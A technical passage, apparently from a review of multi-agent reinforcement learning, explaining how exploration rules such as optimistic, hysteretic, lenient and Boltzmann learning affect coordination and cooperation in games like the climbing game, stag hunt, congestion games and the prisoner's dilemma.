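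Claus and Boutilier's penalty game can combine the two problems. The agents get 10 if both choose a or both choose c, and 2 if both choose b. They receive a penalty if one chooses a and the other c, and get 0 otherwise. With a penalty of 100, a and c each average −30 with a partner who chooses at random, while b averages 0.7.

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, found that how often ordinary Q-learners succeeded in this game depended on how fast their temperature fell. When it fell by 10% per round, they succeeded in none of 1,000 runs. They succeeded in 97% of runs when it fell by 0.3% per round, but only 73% when it fell by 0.2%.

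### Optimistic learning

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a rule for agents that assume their partners will learn to do their part. A low reward then probably means that a partner was exploring, so the agent ignores it. In a game with one state, the update is

$$Q(a)\leftarrow\max\{Q(a),\,r\}$$

In the climbing game, the Q-values start at −30, the lowest possible reward. Once the agents have tried every combination of actions, the row agent's Q-values for a, b and c are 11, 7 and 5, and the column agent's are 11, 7 and 6, so both choose a.

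To avoid miscoordination, each agent also keeps its preferred action until another action has a higher Q-value. If the agents first earn 10 by both choosing a, they stay with a even after they explore and also earn 10 by both choosing b. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that their method finds the best joint policy in any shared-reward game without randomness.

Random rewards can mislead an optimistic learner. In a partly random version of the climbing game, the reward of 7 for both choosing b is replaced by either 14 or 0, with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an optimistic learner values b at 14, the highest reward it has received, and so prefers b to a.

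### Hysteretic learning

Matignon and her co-authors introduced a compromise in *Hysteretic Q-Learning* (2007). Instead of ignoring low rewards, the agent learns from them more slowly. It uses a learning rate α when the reward exceeds its estimate, and a smaller rate β when the reward falls short:

$$Q(a)\leftarrow\begin{cases}Q(a)+\alpha\,[r-Q(a)] & \text{if } r\ge Q(a)\\ Q(a)+\beta\,[r-Q(a)] & \text{if } r<Q(a)\end{cases}$$

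Suppose α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and the partner chooses at random. The row agent's estimate for a settles, on average, where the upward and downward corrections balance:

$$0.1\,(11-Q)=0.01\,\big[(Q-0)+(Q+30)\big]\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q\approx6.7$$

By the same method, the row agent's estimates for b and c are about 4.8 and 4.2, and the column agent's are 3.3 and 5.4. Both agents now prefer a. But if β were more than a seventh of α, the column agent would prefer c.

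The coin toss requires a larger β. If both agents keep choosing b in the partly random game, their estimate for b settles at 14/(1 + β/α). With β a tenth of α, that is 12.7, above the 11 they would get by both choosing a. To bring the estimate below 11, β would have to be more than 0.27 times α. No fixed ratio is both small enough for agents to discount low rewards caused by a partner's exploration and large enough for them to value the coin toss correctly.

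### Lenient learning

A lenient learner changes how forgiving it is over time. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has its own temperature T, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% whenever the agent takes that action. The agent always learns from a reward that is at least as high as its estimate. It learns from a lower reward only with probability

$$1-e^{-1/(\theta T)}$$

where θ sets how long the leniency lasts. With θ = 10, the agent counts 0.2% of low rewards at first, about 5% after it has taken the action 640 times and 63% after 1,240 times. On average, this is like hysteretic learning with a β that gradually rises to equal α. The agent starts as an optimist, while its partner is still exploring, and ends as an ordinary Q-learner.

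The average temperature of the agent's actions also controls its Boltzmann exploration, and the agent stops exploring when that average falls below 2.

Wei and Luke ran each rule 10,000 times on three versions of the climbing game. In the fully random version, every reward is a coin toss with the same average as before. The table shows how often both agents learned to choose a:

| Learning rule | Fixed rewards | Partly random | Fully random |
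|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Optimistic | 100% | 28% | 39% |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 75% | 26% |
| Lenient | 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

The exact percentages depend on the settings. Matignon and colleagues reported 7% for optimistic learners in the partly random game. Hysteretic learners reached 82% in that game and 0% in the fully random one. The researchers' preferred rule, which tracks how often an action earns its highest reward so far, reached 58% in the fully random game.

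Wei and Luke tuned every rule separately for each game. Their best θ for lenient learning was 10 million with fixed rewards, 1,000 with partly random rewards and 10 with fully random rewards. The right amount of leniency depended on how random the rewards were, which a designer may not know in advance. Lenient learners also did much worse in the climbing game when their Q-values started above 10, because they were slow to lower estimates that were too high.

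Changing only one agent's learning rule can make the best outcome less likely. When Wei and Luke paired a lenient learner with an ordinary Q-learner at its default settings, the pair reached the best outcome in 27 of 10,000 runs with fixed rewards, compared with 1,661 for two ordinary Q-learners. A lenient learner paired with an optimistic one reached it in 9,933 runs.

More agents can also make coordination harder. In a larger penalty game with random rewards, Matignon and colleagues found that ordinary Q-learners succeeded in 98% of runs with three agents but only 6% with four. Yet in another of their simulations, 270 ordinary Q-learners controlled a surface that pushed an object towards a target. After 300 trials, they needed about 20 steps, compared with a minimum of about three. At most 16 agents could affect the object at once, so the number of agents that interact may matter more than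 the total.

Researchers have since applied optimism to policy-gradient learners. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relates optimism to a preference for risk and points out that the opposite approach, training agents to be cautious about unpredictable partners, may prevent them from ever reaching the best joint outcome.

### Actions that die out in large games

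The climbing game is small and its rewards are unusually awkward. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2025) studies more typical games, with randomly drawn rewards and many actions per agent. The agreement between the agents' rewards varies from zero-sum games to games in which all agents receive the same reward. The agents follow the smooth Boltzmann equation.

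As in the stag hunt, where the agents end up can depend on where they start, but only below a critical temperature. For a large number of agents p, the critical temperature is approximately

$$T_{\text{crit}}=(1+\rho)\sqrt{e\,(p-1)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between two agents' rewards, and T is on a scale that adjusts for the number of actions. The correlation is 1 when rewards are identical and close to 0 in a zero-sum game with many agents. Agents with a shared reward therefore need about twice as much randomness to guarantee a single outcome.

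Chan and colleagues also found that agents almost never choose some actions. When an agent has N actions, the average probability of an action is 1/N. In coordination games, the theory predicts that the probabilities of some actions shrink faster than 1/N as N grows. Near the critical temperature, this happens to between 0.01% and 1% of actions. The fraction may be much larger at lower temperatures, but the theory can't be used to calculate it there.

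The theory suggests that agents with a shared reward can almost stop trying some of their actions, even at fairly high temperatures. It doesn't establish that the actions needed for the best outcome are among the ones they almost stop trying. A Boltzmann learner also never drops an action completely in a finite game, and the simulations were only broadly consistent with the predictions.

### Ensembles of value estimates

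Agents can also try to work out where they need to coordinate. Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent five neural networks that estimated Q-values separately. During training, the agent chose the action with the highest

$$\text{average estimate}+c\times\text{standard deviation of the estimates}$$

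where c is a positive constant. In the foraging task, the reward for trying to pick up a heavy item depends on whether another robot helps, so networks trained on different samples disagree about it. The formula makes the robots try that action more often, which gives them more chances to succeed together. As they learn to cooperate reliably, the networks come to agree and the extra exploration fades.

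The agents also learned from the average of the five networks' predictions, which made training steadier. In tests they chose actions by majority vote, so one bad estimate was less likely to spoil their coordination.

Across 21 tasks with shared rewards, this method, called EMAX, improved the results of independent deep Q-learners by 60%. It also improved two methods with centralized training, VDN by 47% and QMIX by 538%. The QMIX gain is so large partly because QMIX without EMAX earned no reward in several tasks. EMAX trains five networks, which takes much more computation.

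These results don't show that ensembles overcome relative overgeneralization. A failed attempt to lift a heavy item earns nothing, but a failed attempt at the best outcome in the climbing game can earn −30. More frequent attempts may help when success is rare and failure isn't penalized, but in the climbing game the average reward for action a remains negative until the partner usually chooses a too.

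### Centralized training and credit assignment

A shared reward can be enough in small games if the agents are trained together rather than separately. In the climbing game, a central learner could keep an estimate for each of the nine joint actions, find the one with a reward of 11, and tell both agents to choose a. In larger games, the number of joint actions soon becomes too large for this method.

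Letting each agent observe the others' actions isn't enough. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that learned the value of every joint action but still chose separately. Each agent valued its own actions by averaging these joint values, weighted by how often its partner had chosen each action. Against a random partner, the row agent's averages are again −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. These agents did little better than independent learners until Claus and Boutilier changed how the agents explored.

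In the penalty game, purely optimistic agents did badly because they couldn't coordinate on one of the two best outcomes. When they gave more weight to outcomes their partner was likely to help bring about, they reached one of the best outcomes every time.

Many methods with centralized training combine a separate value for each agent instead of storing a value for every joint action. VDN adds these values together. The closest such fit to the climbing game's nine rewards, weighted equally, gives each joint action its row average plus its column average minus the overall average of −3.4. The fitted value is −6.3 − 6.3 + 3.4 = −9.2 when both agents choose a, and 1.7 + 3.7 + 3.4 = 8.8 when both choose c. The central learner therefore favors both agents choosing c, the same mistake the independent learners make.

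QMIX allows more complicated combinations of the agents' values, provided that the team's value never falls when an agent's own value rises. Each agent must still rank its actions the same way whatever the others choose, but in the climbing game the row agent's best action depends on its partner's choice. Centralized training doesn't always perform better in practice. Schäfer and colleagues found that independent Q-learners with ensembles beat MAPPO, a policy-gradient method with centralized training, in four of six warehouse tasks.

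Better credit assignment doesn't solve the problem in the climbing game. Against a random partner, the term that a difference reward subtracts changes the average reward of every action by the same amount. With c as the default action, the row agent's averages for a, b and c become −8, −7.3 and 0, so c still looks best by the same margin. Difference rewards help an agent learn its average contribution faster, but here that average steers it away from the best joint action.

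A reward designer could still solve the climbing game as in the stag hunt, by temporarily giving each agent a bonus of more than 10 for choosing action a. But the designer would need to know which joint action to aim for.

*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* proves that independent learners with a suitable learning rule can converge to the best outcome for the team, even when chance affects how the environment changes. The agents observe the state of the whole environment and their own costs, but not one another's actions.

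## Whether exploration helps or harms the group

Exploration can help or harm the group. In the climbing game, each agent's exploration made the best action look bad to its partner, while in the hysteresis mechanism, a temporary rise in exploration freed the agents from a poor equilibrium. Temporary exploration tends to lead to the outcome that is safer against an unpredictable partner, which may be better or worse for the group. Lasting exploration helps the group when an agent's random choices benefit the others more than they harm the agent itself.

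Leonardos and Piliouras proved that exploration can raise or lower agents' rewards by an arbitrarily large factor. For any number M, they construct one game in which temporary exploration divides both agents' eventual rewards by M, and another in which it multiplies them by M. They compare rewards after exploration stops, so the difference comes entirely from where the agents settle. Only one of the two agents needs to explore for this to happen.

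### A temporary spell

Their version of the stag hunt has these rewards:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability y, hunting stag earns 3y on average and hunting hare earns 1.5 + 0.5y. The two are equal at y = 0.6, so an agent should hunt stag only if its partner does so more than 60% of the time. If the partner chooses at random, y is 0.5, and hare earns 1.75 while stag earns 1.5.

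Suppose two Boltzmann learners have settled on stag at a temperature of T = 0.2. They hunt stag 99% of the time and earn about 2.97 each. As T rises, they hunt stag less often, and above about 0.36 the stag-hunting rest point disappears. At T = 1, each hunts stag 35% of the time. When T falls back to 0.2, the rest point reappears, but the agents would return to it only if both hunted stag more than about 65% of the time. They settle on hare instead and earn 1.5 each from then on.

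The same thing happens if only one agent explores. Once it chooses almost at random, its partner does better with hare and switches. Hare then becomes the better choice for the explorer too, and remains so after it stops exploring.

The games in the proof show how little separates a huge loss from a huge gain. With M = 50, each agent's rewards are:

| Agent's action | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
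|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100 | 0 in the first game, 1.5 in the second |
| **B** | 99 | 2 |

The two games differ only in what an agent gets for choosing A when the other chooses B. Both games have one equilibrium where both agents choose A and get 100 each, and another where both choose B and get 2 each. In the first game, A is the better choice only if the other agent picks it more than two-thirds of the time, so a period of exploration moves the agents from the equilibrium worth 100 each to the one worth 2. In the second game, the threshold is one-third, and the same period of exploration moves them from the equilibrium worth 2 each to the one worth 100.

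Leonardos and Piliouras express the general condition for two-action coordination games in terms of these thresholds. They compare the stag hunt with two other games:

| Game | Rewards if both choose A | Rewards if both choose B | First agent prefers A if the second's chance of A is above | Second agent prefers A if the first's chance of A is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (A is stag) | 3, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
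| Pareto coordination | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Battle of the sexes | 1.5, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

In the last two games, agents who choose different actions get nothing.

When both thresholds are above 0.5, enough exploration always leads to B. In this case, the quantal response equilibria for all pairs of temperatures form a surface with two separate pieces. On one piece, both agents choose A more often than the thresholds require, and on the other, both choose A less than half the time. When the agents explore heavily, they choose almost at random, and only the second piece remains. As they stop exploring, they stay on that piece and end up at B. This harms them in the stag hunt but helps them in the Pareto coordination game, where B is better for both.

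In the battle of the sexes, the thresholds lie on opposite sides of 0.5, so the surface is a single connected sheet and the agents can end up at either equilibrium. An agent that explores alone gives the other its preferred outcome. Suppose both are choosing A and the first agent starts to choose at random. The second then earns 0.5 on average from A and 1 from B, so it switches to B, and the first must follow. If they start at B and the second agent explores instead, the first earns 0.75 on average from A and 0.5 from B, and the pair moves to A. If both explore, the one that stops first has the advantage. In Leonardos and Piliouras's simulations, the same period of exploration by the first agent led to different outcomes depending on when and how much the second explored.

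Game theorists call B the risk-dominant equilibrium when the two thresholds add up to more than 1. Equivalently, the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is larger at B than at A. In the stag hunt, that product is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for hare and 1 × 1 = 1 for stag. Risk dominance determines the result of a long enough spell when both thresholds are on the same side of 0.5, but not in games like the battle of the sexes.

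In symmetric games, the risk-dominant equilibrium also has the highest potential, a function that rises whenever an agent improves its own reward. If the agents also share a reward, the potential is that reward, so with two actions a period of exploration leads them to the better equilibrium. With three actions this can fail, as in the climbing game.

Larger games also gave mixed results. Leonardos and Piliouras simulated two agents with ten actions each in a game with a randomly drawn potential of at most 10. They started the agents near each of the 100 combinations of actions. With one exploration schedule, every pair ended at the best combination, wherever it started. When the second agent explored less, every pair ended at a potential of 9.56. Exploration under this second schedule helped most pairs but hurt those that had started near the best combination.

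### Lasting exploration

Permanent exploration can help even in the prisoner's dilemma, where temporary exploration has no lasting effect. The Boltzmann learners at T = 1 earned more than they would at the Nash equilibrium, and two agents who chose by coin toss would earn even more, 2.25 each. Chance cooperation raises the total because an agent that cooperates against a defector loses 1, while the defector gains 4.

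In the stag hunt, an agent that tries stag alone loses 1.5 while its partner gains only 0.5. With permanent exploration at T = 1, each agent gets about 1.45, slightly less than it would get at the worse of the two equilibria.

Congestion can resemble the prisoner's dilemma. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, studied drivers who choose between three routes through a network. Let u, d and c be the shares of drivers who take the routes called up, down and cross. The travel costs are

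$$\text{up}: 1+u+c,\qquad \text{down}: 1+d+c,\qquad \text{cross}: 1+c$$

The cross route is never slower for an individual driver, so at the Nash equilibrium everyone takes it and has a travel time of 2. If half the drivers took the up route and half took the down route, everyone's travel time would be 1.5. This is a version of the Braess paradox, in which closing a road can make everyone's journey faster. If drivers chose among the three routes at random, their average travel time would be about 1.56, close to the best possible.

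Carissimo and colleagues used Q-learners with ε-greedy exploration at a small constant rate. Some populations settled at the Nash equilibrium, and others cycled. In a cycle, drivers suddenly abandon the cross route and travel times fall towards the optimum. The cross route then looks attractive again, and drivers gradually return to it. Average travel time over a cycle can be lower than at the Nash equilibrium.

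These cycles depend on out-of-date estimates, which arise because an ordinary Q-learner updates only its estimate for the route it has just taken. Carissimo and colleagues also let drivers learn from the travel times on routes they had not taken. Populations tended to cycle and do well when they learned quickly from their own journeys and slowly from the other routes, and tended to reach the Nash equilibrium when these speeds were reversed. A constant exploration rate was therefore not enough to produce the benefit.

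The learning rate also mattered in *Trust or Check?* (2026), which simulates a game where users can pay to monitor an AI system and creators can cooperate or defect. With a low learning rate and an exploration rate of 0.1, 56% of creators still cooperated when monitoring cost 2. Cooperation was lower with an exploration rate of 0.01 or a higher learning rate.

### Games with changing states

The examples so far repeat the same game every round. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what exploration does when the agents' actions also change their environment. Their actor–critic learners keep Q-values and a policy separately and adjust the policy towards actions with higher Q-values. Each agent also gets a bonus of T times the entropy of its choices, as in the Boltzmann equation.

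The effect of T is easiest to see in terms of preferences. Let z be the logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability and that of a reference action in the same state. It is 0 if the two are equally likely and positive if the agent prefers the first. If the Q-values adjust much faster than the policy, then, apart from a constant that sets the speed,

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=D-Tz$$

where D is the action's Q-value minus that of the reference action. The term −Tz is a damping term, which pulls every preference back towards 0, and pulls harder on stronger preferences. If D stayed at 1 and T were 0.5, z would settle at 2, giving the action a probability of 0.88 when there are two actions.

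Solving the equation shows how long an agent's past affects it:

$$z(t)=e^{-Tt}z(0)+\int_0^t e^{-T(t-s)}D(s)\,ds$$

With exploration level T, an agent's initial preference fades to about 37% of its size after a time of 1/T. Without exploration, the preference never fades and every past difference in value between actions keeps its full weight, so an agent that once had good reason to defect can keep favouring defection long after that reason has gone.

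Geng and colleagues proved that without exploration, learners can't reliably settle at any equilibrium where all actions have positive probability. If one follows many pairs of learners that start close together, a weighted measure of the volume they occupy in the space of preferences never changes. They therefore can't all close in on a single point. With exploration they can, and an equilibrium is stable if and only if

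$$\max_k \operatorname{Re}\lambda_k(J) < T$$

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of D with respect to the agents' preferences, evaluated at the equilibrium. Its eigenvalues λ give the rates at which a small deviation would grow through its effect on the Q-values. The equilibrium is stable if the damping exceeds the fastest of these rates.

In the stag hunt, when both agents hunt stag with probability x, the largest eigenvalue is 2.5x(1 − x). At T = 0.2, the stag-hunting equilibrium is stable because its eigenvalue, about 0.02, is below T, while the equilibrium near x = 0.65 is unstable because its eigenvalue is 0.57. Raising T also moves the equilibria, so more exploration can stabilise one equilibrium and eliminate another.

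Geng and colleagues tested exploration in a version of matching pennies with two states. In state A, the first agent wins if the coins match, and in state B, it wins if they differ. The state switches whenever the first agent plays heads. Without exploration, the behaviour of agents that cared only about the current round cycled in closed loops. With a discount factor of 0.95, it became chaotic, and changing the initial probabilities by only 0.001 led to a completely different path. With exploration at T = 0.1, learners from all ten starting points converged to playing heads half the time in both states.

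This made the agents predictable but didn't change social welfare. In every round, one agent gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the total is always 1. Whether stability is worth having in such a game depends on the designer's other goals.

In the other example, exploration could greatly change the total reward. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in a prosperous environment. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 5, so mutual cooperation earns 4 each and mutual defection earns 0. If either agent defects, the environment degrades and both get nothing until it recovers. The chance of recovery is 0.05 per round, so recovery takes 20 rounds on average.

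Suppose both agents cooperate with probability p in the prosperous state. Cooperating is then better than defecting by

$$D=\gamma\,p\,(V_{\text{prosperous}}-V_{\text{degraded}})-1$$

where each V is the discounted reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. Cooperation costs 1 now, and if the other agent also cooperates it preserves the environment. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and full cooperation, the two values are 40 and about 12.4, so cooperating is better by almost 24. If the other agent always defects, the environment will degrade anyway and defecting is better by 1.

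The environment has thus turned the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, with one stable outcome near cooperation and another near defection. But when two agents behave alike, cooperation becomes worthwhile once p exceeds about 0.48, whereas stag required 0.6. Exploration at the level of a coin toss therefore favours cooperation here. Solving the equations for two such agents gives these stable outcomes:

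| T | Probability of cooperating in the prosperous state | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 or almost 1, depending on the start | 0.03 or 4.0 |
| 1.5 | Almost 1 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.52 or almost 1, depending on the start | 0.13 or 3.9 |
| 5.5 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

Geng and colleagues found that about half of all starting points led to cooperation when the exploration level T was 0.5. At T = 1.5 all of them did, because the outcome near defection had disappeared. Raising T further also damps the agents' preference for cooperating. At T = 5.5 they choose almost at random, and since one defection is enough to degrade the environment, they spend about 94% of their time in the degraded state.

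The benefit of exploration also depends on how much the agents value future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.5, the threshold for cooperation rises from 0.48 to 0.64. Full cooperation is still an equilibrium, but a period of exploration would lead a cooperating pair to defect, just as it led the stag hunters to switch to hunting hare.

### Competitive games and large groups

Exploration has its most dependable effect in competitive games. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) studies networks in which each agent plays a two-player game with each of its neighbours, using the same strategy against all of them. The agents' rewards, suitably weighted, sum to zero across the network. Such a network can have many Nash equilibria that give the agents different rewards. If every agent explores at a positive temperature, however small,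 the network has exactly one quantal response equilibrium, and Boltzmann learners converge to it from any starting point where all actions have positive probability.

The proof measures how far the agents' strategies x are from the equilibrium strategies p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖x) = Σ p ln(p/x). This is 0 only when the two are the same. Competition by itself makes the agents circle at a constant weighted distance, because the effects of their rewards cancel out across the network. The entropy terms remain:

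$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(p_k\|x_k)=-\sum_k w_kT_k\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_k\|x_k)+\mathrm{KL}(x_k\|p_k)\big]$$

where w_k is agent k's weight. The right-hand side is negative until the agents reach the equilibrium, so the distance keeps shrinking.

The proof requires all the agents to explore. In one simulation, seven agents in a line each tried to match the next agent's action and differ from the previous one's. Without exploration, some of them ended up with a different strategy in each of 100 runs. When only the first three explored, the strategies of the fourth and sixth agents still varied from run to run. When all seven explored, every run had the same result.

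In games that aren't purely competitive, a small amount of exploration may not be enough. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, worked out how much is sufficient. If every pair of neighbours plays the same game, Boltzmann learners converge to a single equilibrium whenever every agent's temperature satisfies

$$T>\tfrac12\,\sigma\,\|G\|$$

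The number σ measures how far neighbours' interests coincide. It is the norm of the sum of their two reward matrices, lined up so that each entry refers to the same pair of actions, and it is 0 if one neighbour's gain is always the other's loss. The number ‖G‖ measures how densely connected the network is. For a game with σ = 2, the sufficient temperatures are:

| Network | 15 agents | 100 agents |
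|---|---|---|
| Ring, where each agent has two neighbours | 2 | 2 |
| Star, where all the others connect to one agent | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| Fully connected | 14 | 99 |

The formula indicates that the stability of learning depends more on how many others each agent is connected to than on the total number of agents. Earlier work had suggested that learning becomes less stable as the number of agents grows. In simulations consistent with the formula, the temperature needed for stable learning stayed the same as a ring network grew, but rose in proportion to the number of agents in a fully connected network.

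*Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to randomly generated networks, using a version of the condition that requires twice the temperature. In its simulations, 200 agents with few neighbours converged even with little exploration. A designer who can't control how much agents explore might therefore stabilise them by limiting which agents interact, for instance by shortening robots' communication range.

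These conditions are sufficient but can be much stronger than necessary. For the two stag hunters, σ is 7 and ‖G‖ is 1, so the formula requires a temperature above 3.5, but only one equilibrium remains once the temperature exceeds about 0.36. At 3.5 the agents would hunt stag 48% of the time, which is almost random. A single stable equilibrium can also be a bad one, as it is for these hunters.

Hussain and colleagues recognise that high temperatures keep agents away from Nash equilibrium. The most that agent k could gain by changing its strategy alone is

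$$T_k\Big[\max_i\ln x_{ki}-\sum_i x_{ki}\ln x_{ki}\Big]$$

For the prisoner's dilemma at T = 1, this gives the 0.28 per round that each agent loses by not always defecting. One proposed scheme starts with enough exploration for the agents to converge, then repeatedly lowers the temperature of whichever agent has the most to gain, and stops when the agents no longer converge. In tests on 500 random games with 15 agents in a ring, the scheme brought agents closer to a Nash equilibrium. That is useful if the designer wants a Nash equilibrium, but in the prisoner's dilemma it would lead the agents back towards mutual defection.

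### When agents differ in how much they explore

The exploration rates discussed so far were set in advance. If agents that earn more reward replace those that earn less, the population's exploration rate can evolve, and the rate that spreads may not be the best one for the group.

*Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) examines whether exploration helps or harms the group in public goods games. Each agent decides whether to contribute 1 unit, and everyone receives a reward that depends on the number of contributors. The agents are Boltzmann Q-learners. In the simulations, an agent dies with a fixed probability in each round, and agents with higher average rewards are more likely to produce its replacement.

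When Mintz and Fu gave every agent the same temperature, contributions peaked at an intermediate value, then fell towards 50%, the level produced by random choice, as the temperature rose further. They then used smooth equations to test whether an agent with a slightly different temperature would do better than the rest. Depending on the reward function, selection raised the temperature, lowered it, or moved it to an intermediate value.

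One analysis covered groups of three, where the reward could not fall as more agents contributed. When the reward for three contributors was 10, selection favoured higher temperatures if the reward for two was above a certain threshold. When the maximum reward was 3 or less, selection mostly favoured lower temperatures. The analysis gives no general rule for larger groups, and noise and the computation required limited how far the results could be checked with simulated populations.

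The smooth equations can also miss effects that appear in simulations. In one game, each of five agents got back 0.9 for every 1 it contributed, so contributing always lowered its own payoff slightly. At T = 0.5, the Boltzmann formula gives a 45% chance of contributing, but agents with a high learning rate and a low discount factor contributed 85% of the time after 500 rounds. Predictions that use average rewards to estimate the effect of exploration may therefore fail for agents that react strongly to each round.

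An agent's best exploration rate can also depend on its rival's. In *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026), two agents search for rewards and split any they find at the same site. As one agent explores more, the other's best exploration rate sometimes rises and sometimes falls. When the reward is close and relatively small, the game can have three Nash equilibria, so the rewards alone would not determine how much the pair explored, even if each agent chose its rate perfectly.

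Carissimo and colleagues also studied what happens when a different designer chooses the settings of each driver's algorithm. In the populations with the best cycles, all drivers used the same settings, including fast learning from their own journeys. But a single driver could shorten its own journeys by learning more slowly from them and faster from the other routes, so the settings that benefited the group were not a Nash equilibrium among the designers. At the equilibria they found, drivers used different settings and did little or no better than if everyone had taken the cross route. A traffic authority that controlled every car could therefore keep the benefit of exploration, but competing car makers would have a reason to abandon the settings that produce it.

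## Whether cooperation between Q-learners lasts

The smooth Boltzmann equation predicts that two Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma will end up cooperating about 23% of the time at T = 1, however they start. In simulations, Q-learners often cooperate much more than that. Their cooperation might be an equilibrium, or they might not have finished learning.

Whether cooperation lasts depends largely on whether the agents remember the previous round. Agents without memory can't punish a defection, so mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium for them, although they can take millions of rounds to abandon it. Agents that remember one round can learn policies that make defecting unprofitable.

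### Metastable cooperation

The smooth equation ignores the fact that an ordinary Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken. Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls pointed out this mismatch in 2010 and changed the algorithm to fit the equation. Their frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which makes larger updates for rarer actions, multiplies the learning rate for action *a* by

$$\min\left(\frac{\beta}{\pi(a)},\,1\right)$$

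where π(a) is the probability of the action and β is a constant below 1. The cap at 1 stops a very rare action from causing a huge jump.

Goll and colleagues kept the original algorithm and changed the equation. In their version, the expected change in each Q-value is proportional to the probability of the action:

$$E[\Delta Q(a)]=\alpha\,\pi(a)\Big[r(a)+\gamma\max_b Q(b)-Q(a)\Big]$$

r(a) is the average reward of action a against the other agent's current behaviour. At T = 1, this equation has the same rest point as the smooth one, but the agents can take a very long time to reach it, and some never do.

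In one simulated run with a discount factor of 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.01, the agents initially cooperated with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. They soon cooperated almost all the time and kept doing so for about two million rounds. Then cooperation collapsed. For a while one agent cooperated more than the other, and after that their behaviour oscillated indefinitely.

The Boltzmann formula explains why cooperation lasted so long. When both agents nearly always cooperate, the Q-value of cooperating approaches 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Defecting against a cooperator is worth more, 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, but an agent can learn this only by defecting. If its estimate for defecting is still 3, it defects about once in 163,000 rounds, and each defection corrects only 1% of the error. The agent would therefore need over a million rounds to learn that defecting is better.

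This kind of cooperation is metastable, meaning it lasts a long time but not forever. The cooperation rate barely changes until the collapse, while the Q-value for defecting slowly rises. Goll and colleagues therefore recommend examining all the Q-values.

High starting values prevented these metastable phases. When the Q-values started around 25, the highest value possible in this game, both actions at first did worse than the agents estimated, so the agents kept trying both. A low discount factor also helps prevent these phases. With a discount factor of 0, the Q-value of cooperating can't stay above 3, so an agent whose estimate for defecting is at least 0 still defects at least once in 21 rounds on average. Goll and colleagues found that at 0.97, a pair could cooperate for longer than any feasible simulation could run.

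### Why the agents oscillate

The discount factor also affects what happens after cooperation collapses. At T = 1, agents with a discount factor below about 0.75 settle at the rest point. At about 0.75, the rest point becomes unstable and a stable cycle appears around it, a change called a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. At a discount factor of 0.8, two agents end up in the cycle unless they start with exactly the same probability of cooperating.

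The cycle arises because each agent's estimates lag behind the other's behaviour. If the second agent almost always defects, the first agent's Q-values settle at 5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating, so it cooperates 27% of the time. The second agent's correct Q-values are then about 10.4 for defecting and 9.1 for cooperating, which would make it cooperate about a fifth of the time. But it cooperates so rarely that its estimate for cooperating stays far too low.

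As that estimate slowly rises, the second agent cooperates more, and both of the first agent's actions become more valuable. The first agent defects more often than it cooperates, so its estimate for defecting rises faster and it almost stops cooperating. This lowers the second agent's rewards, and the second agent's estimate for defecting falls fastest, so it cooperates even more. The agents have now swapped roles, and the process repeats.

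A higher discount factor makes the Q-value estimates lag further behind their correct values. At 0.8, a change of 1 in the average reward of the best action changes its correct Q-value by 5, so the agent has more to relearn each time the other agent changes its behaviour.

### Spontaneous coupling

Agents with ε-greedy exploration can cooperate for a similar reason. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that two such learners without memory can alternate between periods of cooperation and defection, cooperating most of the time.

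For example, with the usual rewards, a discount factor of 0 and ε = 0.1, the Q-value of cooperating stays near 3 while both agents cooperate. An agent that occasionally defects gets 5, so its Q-value for defecting gradually rises above 3 and it starts to defect regularly. The other agent soon switches to defecting too.

Defecting now earns only 1. Each agent defects in 95% of rounds, so its estimate for defecting falls more than ten times as fast as its estimate for cooperating, which still mostly reflects the time when the other agent was cooperating too. The estimate for cooperating soon becomes higher, and both agents return to cooperation.

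Q-learners that explore independently can still develop correlated estimates, which Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. The agents tend to switch between cooperating and defecting at nearly the same time, so each learns about an action mainly when the other is taking the same action. The coupling disappears if the agents update all their estimates at the same speed.

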